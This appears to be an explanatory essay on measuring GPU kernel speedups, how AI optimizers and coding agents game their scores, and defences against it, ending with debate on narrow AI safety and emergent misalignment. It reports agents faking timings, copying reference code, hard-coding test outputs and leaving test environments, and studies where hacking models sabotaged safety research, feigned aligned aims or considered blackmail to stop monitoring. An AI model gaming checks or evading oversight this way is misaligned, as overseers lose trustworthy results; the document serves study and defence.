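The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product. It suits ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. Suppose one kernel is twice as fast as its baseline and another is half as fast. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, and it is still 1 if the baseline and new kernels are swapped. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 both ways, so each set appears faster than the other.

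The geometric mean also limits the effect of a single false result. If 99 kernels match PyTorch's speed and one has the ReLU exploit's speedup of 374, the arithmetic mean is 4.7 and the geometric mean is 1.06.

Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean of the speedups accounts for how long each task runs. Suppose a program has two tasks, one that takes 10 seconds and one that takes 0.1. A new set of kernels slows the long task to 20 seconds and makes the short one 100 times faster. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is about 50 and the geometric mean is about 7, but the program now takes nearly twice as long. When the tasks belong to one program, total time is the right measure.

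An average speedup also depends on which tasks it includes. Zhang and colleagues average only over tasks that a model solved correctly. Tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on level 1 from 0.90 to 1.25, even though the kernels hadn't become faster. The share of tasks solved fell from 99% to 83%, and the lost tasks were mostly slow ones involving long sums, whose rounding errors exceeded the stricter limit. If the other results stayed the same, the 16 lost kernels must have taken about six times as long as PyTorch on average.

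SOL-ExecBench avoids this by giving an incorrect kernel a score of zero and keeping it in the average. Its arithmetic mean is reasonable because every score lies between 0 and 1, so no single task can dominate the average. Another option is to count a failed task as a speedup of 1, since a user would keep PyTorch for it. A user could also keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower, so GPT-5.5's kernels, which were faster on 53% of the tasks, might still be useful despite an average of 0.88. The user would then need the result for each task and a second timing to confirm it.

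### How much of the program gets faster?

A real, well-measured speedup may still make little difference. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of a program's runtime and becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole program:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Making a kernel that takes 2% of the runtime 100 times faster gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.98 + 0.0002), or 1.02, and saves just under 2% of the time. Making that kernel infinitely fast would save 2%. A 1.5-fold gain on half the runtime gives an overall speedup of 1.2 and saves 17%.

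The law can also expose inconsistent claims. For the same matrix multiplication followed by four small operations, this time in BF16, Zhang and colleagues estimate that PyTorch takes 0.55 milliseconds, including 0.4 for the multiplication. If GPT-5.5's kernel sped up only the four small operations, the speedup could not exceed 0.55 / 0.4, or 1.38, even if those operations took no time. The measured speedup was 1.70, so either the estimated times are wrong or the kernel also made the multiplication faster.

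A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak GPU memory use than PyTorch. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory might crash a large job that used to run.

Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. An auditor would want both numbers, which by Amdahl's law imply that the kernel took up only about 4 or 5% of the training time, depending on whether the 23% refers to speed or to time saved. A 100-fold speedup of a kernel that takes up 2% of the training time would save about twice as much. On a training run that cost $100 million, a 1% saving would be worth about $1 million.

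## Running a search against a score it can exploit

An audit finds a false speedup only after the search has finished, and by then the search may have used most of its budget refining it. Catching exploits during the search avoids this waste but requires knowing how they arise.

### How exploits enter when nobody asks for them

A search can exploit a flaw in its score through selection alone, even if the model proposing candidates doesn't learn. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes searches for kernels in Metal, the language for Apple's GPUs. A language model with fixed weights proposes one new kernel per round, and the loop keeps whichever of the old and new kernels scores better. If each proposal has a 1% chance of triggering a timing flaw that makes a kernel look 20 times faster, a search of 100 rounds has a 63% chance of hitting the flaw at least once. After that, a kernel that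 really doubles the speed can't replace the one with the false score.

*SpecBench* reports a case from ordinary programming in which the coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler, and the search ranked its attempts by the share of visible tests they passed. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In another, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

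Reinforcement learning is a second route to exploiting the score, because it changes the model that writes the kernels. In the single-attempt version of Baronio and colleagues' training for Kevin, the model writes 16 kernels for each task. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. The algorithm subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting weight determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that kernel.

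A kernel that simply calls the PyTorch reference is correct and has a speedup of 1, so it scores 1.3. Its weight depends on how the other 15 attempts went:

| The other 15 attempts | Weight on the copy | Weight on each honest correct kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 3.87 | – |
| 7 fail, 8 are correct and as fast as PyTorch | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 fail, 8 are correct and twice as fast as PyTorch | 0.06 | 0.96 |

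When the other 15 answers in a group of 16 all fail, the copy gets the largest weight possible. Lowering the copy's score wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Baronio and colleagues conclude that reward hacking typically emerges when the task is too hard for the model. The early model that often copied the reference had only seven billion parameters, and it failed to learn.

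The researchers switched to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and blocked the copying. Training then raised the share of 100 unseen tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup of the best kernel from 0.53 to 1.10. Those figures are based on the best of 16 sequences of eight attempts. A typical single sequence solved 46% of the tasks, with an average speedup of 0.40.

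This account explains copying well, since a model that can write something faster gains little from a copy, but it explains timer exploits less well. A false 20-fold speedup scores far more than a real 1.5-fold one, so training favours it even when the model can solve the task. Nvidia's agents could write good kernels, yet Lin and colleagues still rejected 14.5% of their submissions.

### Timer exploits in CUDA-L1

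*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels with measured speedup as the reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels sent work to extra GPU queues that KernelBench's timer didn't cover, and the overall speedup was 18 times. After the team repaired the evaluation, the average was 3.12 times and the median 1.42. If the 18 was a plain average and the other 168 kernels averaged about 3, the 82 kernels that exploited the timer averaged nearly 50.

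The repair makes the timer wait for every queue before it reads the clock. Li and colleagues say that instructions to the model would not have been enough. They also found three other exploits:

- Some kernels reduced the batch size or another dimension of the task, so there was less to compute.
- Others stored results by the memory address of the input and returned the stored result when an address came up again. The answer was for the wrong input, but in a few cases it fell within the tolerance.
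- A kernel could return a placeholder that did the calculation only when the correctness check compared it with the reference, after the timer had stopped. Users on GitHub reported this one.

The average of 3.12 still covers all 250 KernelBench tasks, including those with nearly constant answers or inefficient reference code. One showcase result is a 64-fold speedup on the same diagonal-matrix task that inflated the AI CUDA Engineer's results. The median therefore better reflects what the model can do.

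### Six exploits in the GPT-5 training

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton. They list six kinds of exploit. In each, PyTorch does the real work, and the custom kernel does nothing useful or never runs. None of the six fakes the timing.

Two detectors look for these exploits. A reachability check starts from the program's main class, follows every name the code refers to, and gives zero reward if it never arrives at a custom kernel. A second copy of GPT-5 then acts as a judge, with a list of known exploits and an extra category for new ones. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how many kernels each detector caught, but the description of the reachability check implies the following:

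| Exploit | What the code does | Reachability check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator directly | Rejects it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Rejects it |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the answer, then copies it with a kernel | Accepts it |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Accepts it |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Accepts it |
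| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Accepts it |

The judge therefore has to catch four of the six. It also shares a starting point with the model it is judging, so the two may have the same blind spots.

The reward encourages these exploits. A correct kernel receives 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)), where speedup is relative to TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. A kernel that matches the compiler receives 0.55, one that is twice as fast receives 0.77, and a wrong one receives 0. A kernel that leaves the work to PyTorch can therefore get about 70% of the reward for doubling the speed. The reward can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from a false timing, even one that shows a 1,000-fold speedup.

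Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share that beat TorchInductor from 14.8% to 21.8%. The geometric mean speedup rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the kernels were still slower than the compiler's on average. The correctness check allows an absolute error of 0.001, the same tolerance that allowed Wafer's broken softmax kernel to pass.

### Public and private scores over 100 steps

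*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often a search's gains fail to carry over. The public and private speedups described at the start come from this study, which *SpecBench* reprints as an appendix. The researchers gave an agent 43 kernel tasks, with 100 steps per task, and ran each task three times. The public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used the kernel.

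| Model | Tasks with a public gain but no private gain | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 |

GPT-5.1-Codex had the fewest such cases but the largest average gap between its public and private improvements.

The researchers call all of these cases reward hacking, but some are probably legitimate kernels. By Amdahl's law, a 1.5-fold speedup of a kernel that takes up 2% of training time saves only 0.7%, which ordinary timing noise can hide. Noise can't explain every case, because if all the kernels were legitimate and their gains too small to detect, only about half would show no private gain. The researchers also describe real faults, such as kernels that disable the gradient calculations training needs, or that work only for a few array shapes.

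The gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Some of this growth is expected, because a task can't count toward the gap until its public score beats the baseline, and more tasks reach that point as the search continues. But the growth also means that most of the later public gains brought no improvement in training speed.

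The researchers also tried "retrospection", in which the agent reviews its own history for signs of hacking. Without it, the average rate on kernels was 78.5%. Reviewing after every improvement in the public score cut this to 59.1%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps cut it to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not help. The 15% result may be luck, since there is no obvious reason why it should work when 10% and 20% don't. On a second benchmark, of scheduling and packing problems, reviewing after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

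### What each defence catches and costs

| Defence | Cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scores | An extra evaluation for each kernel checked | Exploits that work on the held-out test too, such as a timer flaw that both tests share |
| Static rules | Almost nothing to run, but they ban some legitimate code | Anything the rules don't describe |
| Speedup thresholds | A second look at each alarm | Exploits with modest speedups, including every copy of the reference |
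| Language-model judges | A model call per kernel, and false alarms | Whatever the judge doesn't understand |
| Physical limits | One calculation per task | False speedups that stay within the limit |
| Zero reward for detected exploits | No signal on tasks where every attempt scores zero | Undetected exploits |
| Stronger starting models | More computing for every proposal | Subtler exploits |

**Held-out scores** have the best evidence. *Gaming Without an Attacker* hid one input configuration per task from the search, and 16 of 53 apparent wins failed on it. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 44%. It could also be higher, because one extra configuration can't expose every weakness.

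The earlier *Metal-Sci* (2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for three-dimensional Fourier transforms. It ran 2.95 times faster than the starting kernel on the visible sizes, which went up to 128 points along each side. On the held-out size of 256, it ran at 0.23 times the starting kernel's speed. Both timings were accurate, so this is a proxy gap, not an evaluator exploit.

Teams can also show the search harder tests instead of hiding them, with mixed results in *SpecBench*. Adding visible tests that combine several features cut the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 points to 9 on a database task. On the C compiler task, more visible tests widened the gap by 25 points.

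Static rules are quick but crude. Besides PyTorch's operators, Kevin's evaluator bans the Python keywords *try*, *except* and *pass*, which models had used to fall back on the reference but which legitimate programs use too. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which rejects a candidate that delegates all of the task's operations to a framework. As worded, this rule would accept the kernels that Kevin's stronger base model wrote partly in PyTorch.

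The search in that paper can never adopt a candidate that fails a check as its best attempt. It also gives the agent written instructions against cheating but doesn't rely on them for enforcement. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) relies more heavily on instructions. Its agents produced kernels with reported speedups above 1,000 times. Such a kernel could return a stored output after the first run instead of recomputing it. The researchers then added rules against this to every agent's initial prompt. An agent may well follow these rules, but the exploit would still score just as high.

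Speedup thresholds can only flag results for checking. Li and colleagues remeasure a kernel on another GPU when its speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous best, and accept the result if the two measurements agree within 10%. A quarter of the kernels in their final results had speedups above 2.25, so fairly few should exceed 3. But remeasuring on a second GPU of the same type detects only timing noise, because a kernel whose work is partly missed by the timer will show the same false speedup on both.

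Reading the code is more useful. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) inspected extreme speedups by hand and found that some were shortcuts that worked only for that evaluator. The paper acknowledges that these shortcuts are hard to distinguish from legitimate optimization, because engineers also tune programs to the workloads they observe. Its test is whether the speedup remains when equivalent inputs replace the benchmark's own.

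**Language-model judges** can recognise an exploit that no rule describes. Li and colleagues run one when the reward jumps, and show it the three most similar cases from a database of past exploits. They don't report how many exploits it caught or how many solutions it wrongly rejected. In the blog post *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, an engineer working on a METR kernel challenge describes false alarms from the challenge's Claude-based detector, but one person's account doesn't show how common they are.

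**Zero reward** for detected exploits works only as well as the detector. If the model can't solve a task and the detector catches every exploit, all 16 attempts score zero and the model learns nothing. Baronio et al. and Tehrani et al. therefore both insist on a capable starting model. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores for stronger models, but even the strongest had some gap.

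Li and colleagues also cap how far any reward can stand out from the average at 1.5 standard deviations. They justify this number by saying a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but the cap applies to standard deviations, not speedups. The cap stops one false 100-fold result from making every legitimate kernel in its group look bad. It doesn't help when every other kernel in the group fails, because the training normalizes each group's rewards again after the cap, which restores the exploit's full weight.

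### Does a lower rate of hacked submissions mean fewer exploits?

*KernelBot* is an open platform where people and their coding agents compete to write fast GPU kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so competitors can study the checks. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard, the system that now protects the platform, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. KernelGuard combines rules written by experts, a lower limit on plausible runtimes, and a language-model judge. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, KernelGuard adds a rule for it and can then catch later copies without calling the model.

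Over 32 days and three competitions on AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard went live. With this many submissions, the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The measured rate, however, is the true rate of exploits multiplied by the share detected, plus any false alarms. If competitors kept cheating in 3.45% of submissions but moved to methods that escaped detection about 89% of the time, the measured rate would also be 0.37%. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, because an agent that sees its exploit rejected has a reason to stop using it, but it has the same reason to try a different exploit. The number of cheating submissions may also matter less than it seems, since a single agent can resubmit one exploit thousands of times.

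Two checks could help distinguish between these explanations. Organisers could plant known exploits among the submissions and count how many KernelGuard catches. They could also read a random sample of accepted submissions. If the true exploit rate were still 3.45%, a sample of 300 would contain about ten exploits. Finding none would suggest a true rate below about 1%.

### A protocol for a search

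Before the search starts, engineers should test the evaluator with kernels it ought to reject: an empty kernel, one that returns zeros, one that returns a stored answer, one that works in a second queue and one that calls the reference. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes repeating this as a contest between attack and repair. After each repair, engineers should also run a few known-correct kernels, because a check that rejects correct kernels will push the search towards whatever it still accepts.

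The agent should know which array sizes, value ranges and number formats a kernel must handle, but not which of them the held-out test uses. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on AI accelerators, similarly publishes the principles behind its defences but not the details of what triggers them.

The held-out results also should not affect which kernels become parents or appear in the agent's instructions, because the search would then start to optimize for them too. A team can use them to stop a search or reject a finalist, but should write a new held-out test before restarting.

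To trace an exploit back to its origin, the team should log each candidate's source code, parent, raw timings, output size and number format, and every detector's verdict, including for rejected candidates. Two independent timers are useful because a kernel that escapes one may not escape the other. The team should also run the held-out test on a few random candidates as well as the leaders, since the leaders are the most likely to have benefited from luck.

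*CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the safeguards that other kernel-writing systems use. One of these systems, DuoDiscover, re-checks its proxy scores against the true objective. Re-checking every ten steps or so would give an early warning of the widening gap between public and private scores.

**Decide in advance when to stop and read the code.** These triggers would have caught most of the exploits above:

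| What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| A runtime below the chip's physical limit | Stop the search, and check the timer and whether the kernel does all the work |
| A speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous best | Keep the kernel from becoming a parent until someone has read it |
| Ten steps of rising public scores with flat held-out scores | Read the current best kernel and its recent ancestors |
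| Two timers that disagree by more than the usual noise | Look for work outside the timed section |
| A sudden fall in the detectors' rejection rate | Read a random sample of accepted kernels |

Copies of the reference trigger none of these, because their speedups are close to 1. Only static rules, a judge or the random sample will find them.

When someone confirms an exploit, the team should repair the evaluator, rescore the whole archive and resume the search from the new ranking. Removing only the kernel with the confirmed exploit isn't enough, because its descendants may contain the same trick and the search may have found it independently in other kernels. At one minute per kernel, rescoring 10,000 kernels takes about a week on a single GPU. At the 30 minutes per kernel that Li and colleagues used for timing during training, it would take nearly seven months, so a team with an evaluator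 that slow should rescore the leaders and their ancestors first.

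## Does proxy gaming weaken the safety case for narrow AI?

Learned optimizers for chips, kernels and cooling plants are examples of narrow AI. Several prominent researchers want people to build narrow AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually any task a person can. They argue that narrow systems would deliver most of the benefit with much less risk that people lose control. This argument assumes that engineers can specify what a narrow system should do. Cases where optimizers exploit their scores are evidence about how often engineers succeed at this.

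### The argument for narrow systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the safety case for narrow AI in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He worries about systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, such as the capable but narrow AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. Systems with two need major effort to manage, and he would not build systems with all three.

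Aguirre thinks people would "lose surprisingly little" this way. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss. But if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people could still build it later, once they know how to do so safely.

Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar case at a 2024 conference, promising "an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI as long as we don't build AGI". Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarizes a talk in which he counted self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, among the controllable tools. In a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, he contrasted such tools with AI systems that can go out and pursue their own goals.

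The most detailed version of the safety case is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that even superintelligent design services can be safe. The service he describes closely resembles the systems that place macros or write kernels. It turns a person's request into a specification, then formulates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Further screening follows before anyone deploys one. Each component has a limited job, and none is meant to change the world to suit a goal. Drexler adds that optimization keeps components on task, because "off-task activities will incur efficiency costs, and hence will be disfavored".

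Others favour specialized systems mainly for their usefulness. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI and recommend specialization. Their abstract appears in the blog post *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026).

Proxy gaming bears most directly on a premise from another chapter of Aguirre's Keep The Future Human, that narrow AI suits well-defined tasks for which someone can construct a score. AlphaGo fits this unusually well because winning is both its score and its purpose. A chip placer can't be scored on the finished chip, and a kernel writer's score depends on a timer and a correctness check that may both be faulty. AlphaGo is therefore a poor guide to how well people can direct narrow systems in general.

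### Three readings of the same failures

Some people see proxy gaming as a warning about optimization of any kind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a broad tendency for optimization to shift behavior toward whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably. On this view, narrowing the task doesn't help much, because the optimizer still maximizes the score, not what its designers intended. The brake controller was evolved for an extremely narrow task, yet the highest-scoring solutions would have destroyed the aircraft. A much stronger optimizer working on drugs or power grids would find the weaknesses in its score faster, and people might not understand its designs well enough to notice.

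An engineer could answer that every branch of engineering has faulty models and bad tests. Teams re-simulate designs, build prototypes and sign off on them before anyone uses them, so a false score usually wastes some computing time and perhaps embarrasses the team. This answer fits the wider position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate species. None of the learned optimizers that engineers have described for chips, compilers or plants tried to stop its developers from correcting it.

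Another view is that the risk depends on what an optimizer's actions can change, not on whether it is narrow. Aguirre's definition of control partly supports this. He says that tools are neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. People should make the important decisions, and any autonomous part should come with a guarantee that limits what it can do.

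These positions disagree less about what happened than about which systems it will happen to next, so the useful comparisons are between systems.

### What each optimizer can reach

The number of possible actions matters very little to a narrow system's safety. Placing 133 macros on a grid of 900 squares allows roughly 10^393 arrangements, ignoring overlaps, and GCC's settings allow about 10^4461 combinations, but these searches can only choose a layout or a way of compiling the same program. By contrast, an agent that writes kernels can use one line of Python to replace the function that reports the elapsed time, as some of Nvidia's agents did.

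| What the optimizer chooses | Can it alter its own scorer? | How it can still get a false score | Harm if a bad choice gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro coordinates | No | Layouts that the proxy cost rates too highly | A slower chip, or a wasted run of the design flow |
| A choice among meaning-preserving compiler passes | No | A proxy that ignores speed, or a bug in a pass | A slower program, or a wrong one if a pass has a bug |
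| Coil voltages | No, though it moves the plasma that its sensors measure | Errors in the training simulator | A lost plasma and possibly a damaged machine |
| Free-form code, timed from outside its process | Only by breaking out of its process | Skipped work, or code that fits only the test inputs | Wrong results in any program that uses the code |
| Free-form code in the same process as its timer | Yes | All of the above, and a falsified time | The same, with a false record of its speed |

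The compiler row depends on the passes preserving the program's meaning. If two passes run in a rare order delete an instruction that the program needs, the result is smaller, so a search for small code will rank it above every correct version. Restricting a search to safe actions works only as well as the code that makes those actions safe, and a search that tries millions of combinations is quite likely to find an error in that code.

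The table also shows that a system's access to its scorer doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A tokamak controller can't change its reward function, but its mistakes affect a large machine within milliseconds, so it needs an interlock. A kernel that overwrites a clock harms nobody until someone relies on the kernel. A safety case therefore has to limit both the optimizer's access to its evaluator and its effects on everything else.

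Engineers can often move a system to a safer row of the table. They can run a generated kernel in its own process and read the clock from another, as far as the GPU software allows, or they can write a kernel template, prove it correct, and let the optimizer choose only block sizes and thread counts. A kernel made from a template can't skip part of its task, but it also can't merge two operations in a way the template's author didn't foresee. Much of the gain on KernelBench's level 2 tasks comes from merging operations. Safer action spaces therefore lose some of the benefit that advocates of narrow AI promise, and nobody has measured how much.

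The last two rows also complicate Drexler's efficiency argument. He is right that wasted effort lowers a component's score when the score measures the task, but optimization keeps a component focused on whatever the evaluator measures. In the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator, doing the work lowered the score. The most efficient program available was an empty kernel that reused the answer in memory, so selection favoured the off-task activity.

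### Do the errors surface before deployment?

For physical designs, later tests usually catch proxy gaming before the product is used. A chip layout has to go through routing and timing analysis before it is manufactured, so a poor proxy wastes hours of computing, but the flawed layout rarely reaches a customer. A wing section is tested in a fast simulator, then a slower one, then a wind tunnel.

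Software goes through fewer checks between scoring and use. Outsiders found the AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups within four days, but only after publication, and hundreds of less obvious defects remained in the published kernels. A plant controller's commands take effect immediately, so nobody can approve each one, and its engineers must rely on limits set in advance.

Sign-off also has to use a different measurement from the one the optimizer used. The chiller controller that settled exactly on its supply sensor's limit would have passed any inspection that used the same sensor. The sign-off measurement has to stay out of the search, like any held-out test.

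Drexler argues that an adviser that optimizes for results has a reason to manipulate its client, because its advice achieves nothing unless the client follows it. An adviser that optimizes for what would happen if the client followed the advice has no such reason. A correctness check is like the client, since a kernel gets no reward until the check accepts it. A search that rewards acceptance followed by a fast time therefore also rewards getting incorrect kernels past the check. Scoring kernels by their performance in a real program after adoption would remove most of that reward, but the scores would take far longer to collect.

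Aguirre asks for a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. This is hard to supply for designs found by optimization. Engineers usually estimate failure rates by testing many samples, but a large search will probably find and keep even a very rare fault if the fault raises the score. A failure rate measured on random designs is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate of the designs that a search selects. A credible guarantee has to come from tests on the optimizer's final choices or from a proof.

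In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) prefers using a powerful neural network to discover algorithms and then write code with a machine-checked proof, which he calls vericoding, over deploying the network itself. He reports vericoding success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also conjectures that more intelligent networks will let people extract a larger fraction of what the networks have learned, which would make stronger AI easier to control.

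Vericoding is strong protection against evaluator exploits that break correctness. It would stop a kernel from returning a stale answer, as the verified kernels for KernelBench's level 1 tasks already show. But it does little about a badly chosen objective. A placer that minimises wirelength calculates it correctly and produces a legal layout, so a proof of correctness would find no error.

### Does gaming grow with capability?

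Optimizers without a language model become more capable mostly by searching harder. Searching harder against the same proxy can make the actual result worse, as it did with simulated annealing on BlackParrot. This failure doesn't require great intelligence, since simulated annealing dates from the 1980s.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *SpecBench* and in the training of Kevin, stronger models gamed their scores less, presumably because a model that can do the task gains less from faking it. But stronger models produce exploits that are harder to find. For example, a ban on PyTorch operators catches a copied reference but not GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which cheated only at the benchmark's exact input size.

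Safety depends on how often a model exploits the score without being caught. In a hypothetical example, a weak model exploits the score in 10% of its attempts and the checks catch 99% of these exploits, leaving one undetected exploit per 1,000 attempts. A stronger model exploits the score in only 2% of its attempts, but the checks catch only 80% of these exploits, leaving four per 1,000. Published comparisons mostly report either how often models exploit a score or how often a particular detector catches them, and neither figure alone gives the rate of undetected exploits.

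### Is a general model with one job still narrow?

Tegmark's written statement to the US Senate, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, defines narrow systems as those designed and optimized for a specific task or for use in a specific domain. By that definition, both AlphaChip's network and a version of GPT-5 trained to write Triton kernels are narrow, but their capabilities are very different. AlphaChip's network can only output a grid square. GPT-5 was trained on text about timers, benchmarks and the ways programmers have cheated on them, and it can write any program that fits in its answer.

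The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* identifies this as a gap in the 2019 report. From Drexler's work, its author had pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, developers now start from foundation models, which are trained on a huge range of text and then adapted to many tasks.

Drexler answers that a system's knowledge is separate from its task. Machine translation benefits from broad knowledge of the world, but a translator with that knowledge still only translates. This seems right for translation, where the output is text that a person reads. Breadth of knowledge matters much more for a system that writes kernels, because its output runs on a computer, and anything it knows about that computer can affect what happens there.

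By Tegmark's criteria, a language model inside AlphaEvolve's loop has broad knowledge and high ability but little autonomy, since it proposes a program and the loop does the rest. A coding agent that can open files, run commands and inspect the test harness has a good deal of all three. Giving such an agent a single bounded task doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those bounds. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents which left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

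### When learning to exploit a score changes other behavior

Training a general model on a narrow task could also affect its behavior elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. If learning to cheat a kernel timer had this effect, the harm would extend beyond kernels.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models to imitate reward hacking on harmless tasks. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models trained on such demonstrations later exploited new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. Because these models learned by copying written examples, the work is weaker evidence about models that discover exploits while optimizing a score.

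*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes. The researchers first told the models about the loopholes, through either instructions or extra training documents. The models learned to use the loopholes, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

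Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions hinted at both methods. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

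Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model, and two came from staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it a motive to invent a violation. In the other, it learns that a new monitoring system could expose it, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the system. Misalignment rose as the models began to hack, but not in the runs where they never learned to hack.

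Inoculation prompting, which describes reward hacking in the training instructions as acceptable in that setting, prevented most of this. The models hacked just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment seems to depend partly on whether the model represents the hacking as cheating.

The rest of the study gives reason not to check a model by asking for its opinions. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking in direct questions, debates and judgments of its own outputs. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The ranges don't overlap, and the p-value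 of 0.008 is the smallest possible when comparing four runs with five.

Other attempts have found less misalignment. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Reinforcement learning taught most of the models to hack, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. Among runs where the instructions described the loopholes, models in the most affected runs misbehaved in about 4 to 6% of cases on average across the tests, mostly in the two scenarios that Jose and Stastny used. They also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so that remedy may not work for every model.

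*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, reports a similar split. A version of o3-mini that learned to hack during reinforcement learning became more likely to deceive users about its use of tools, while a version that did not learn to hack became less likely to do so. Yet every model in these reward-hacking experiments scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment. In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B discovered many kinds of exploits on their own during training and used some of them on unfamiliar coding tasks, but showed essentially no broader misalignment.

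The spread from one exploit to others looks fairly well established, at least on similar tasks. The spread to sabotage or blackmail occurs in some models but not others. It may depend on the model, the variety of exploits, and whether someone told the model about the loopholes beforehand.

One plausible explanation for the effect, from Jose and Stastny, is that the text a model first learns from already links cheating with bad character. To test the general idea, they wrote documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents and then trained to hack judged ethical questions this way much more often. The same hacking training without the documents made no meaningful difference.

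If that explanation is right, the problem doesn't apply to most systems that place chips or control plasmas. AlphaChip's network wasn't trained on text, so it has no concept of cheating for its training to strengthen. It also only places components on a grid, so it couldn't do something like blackmail. The problem mostly doesn't apply to searches that keep the language model's weights fixed either, such as the AI CUDA Engineer. These searches can pass an exploit from one kernel to the next, but they don't change the model.

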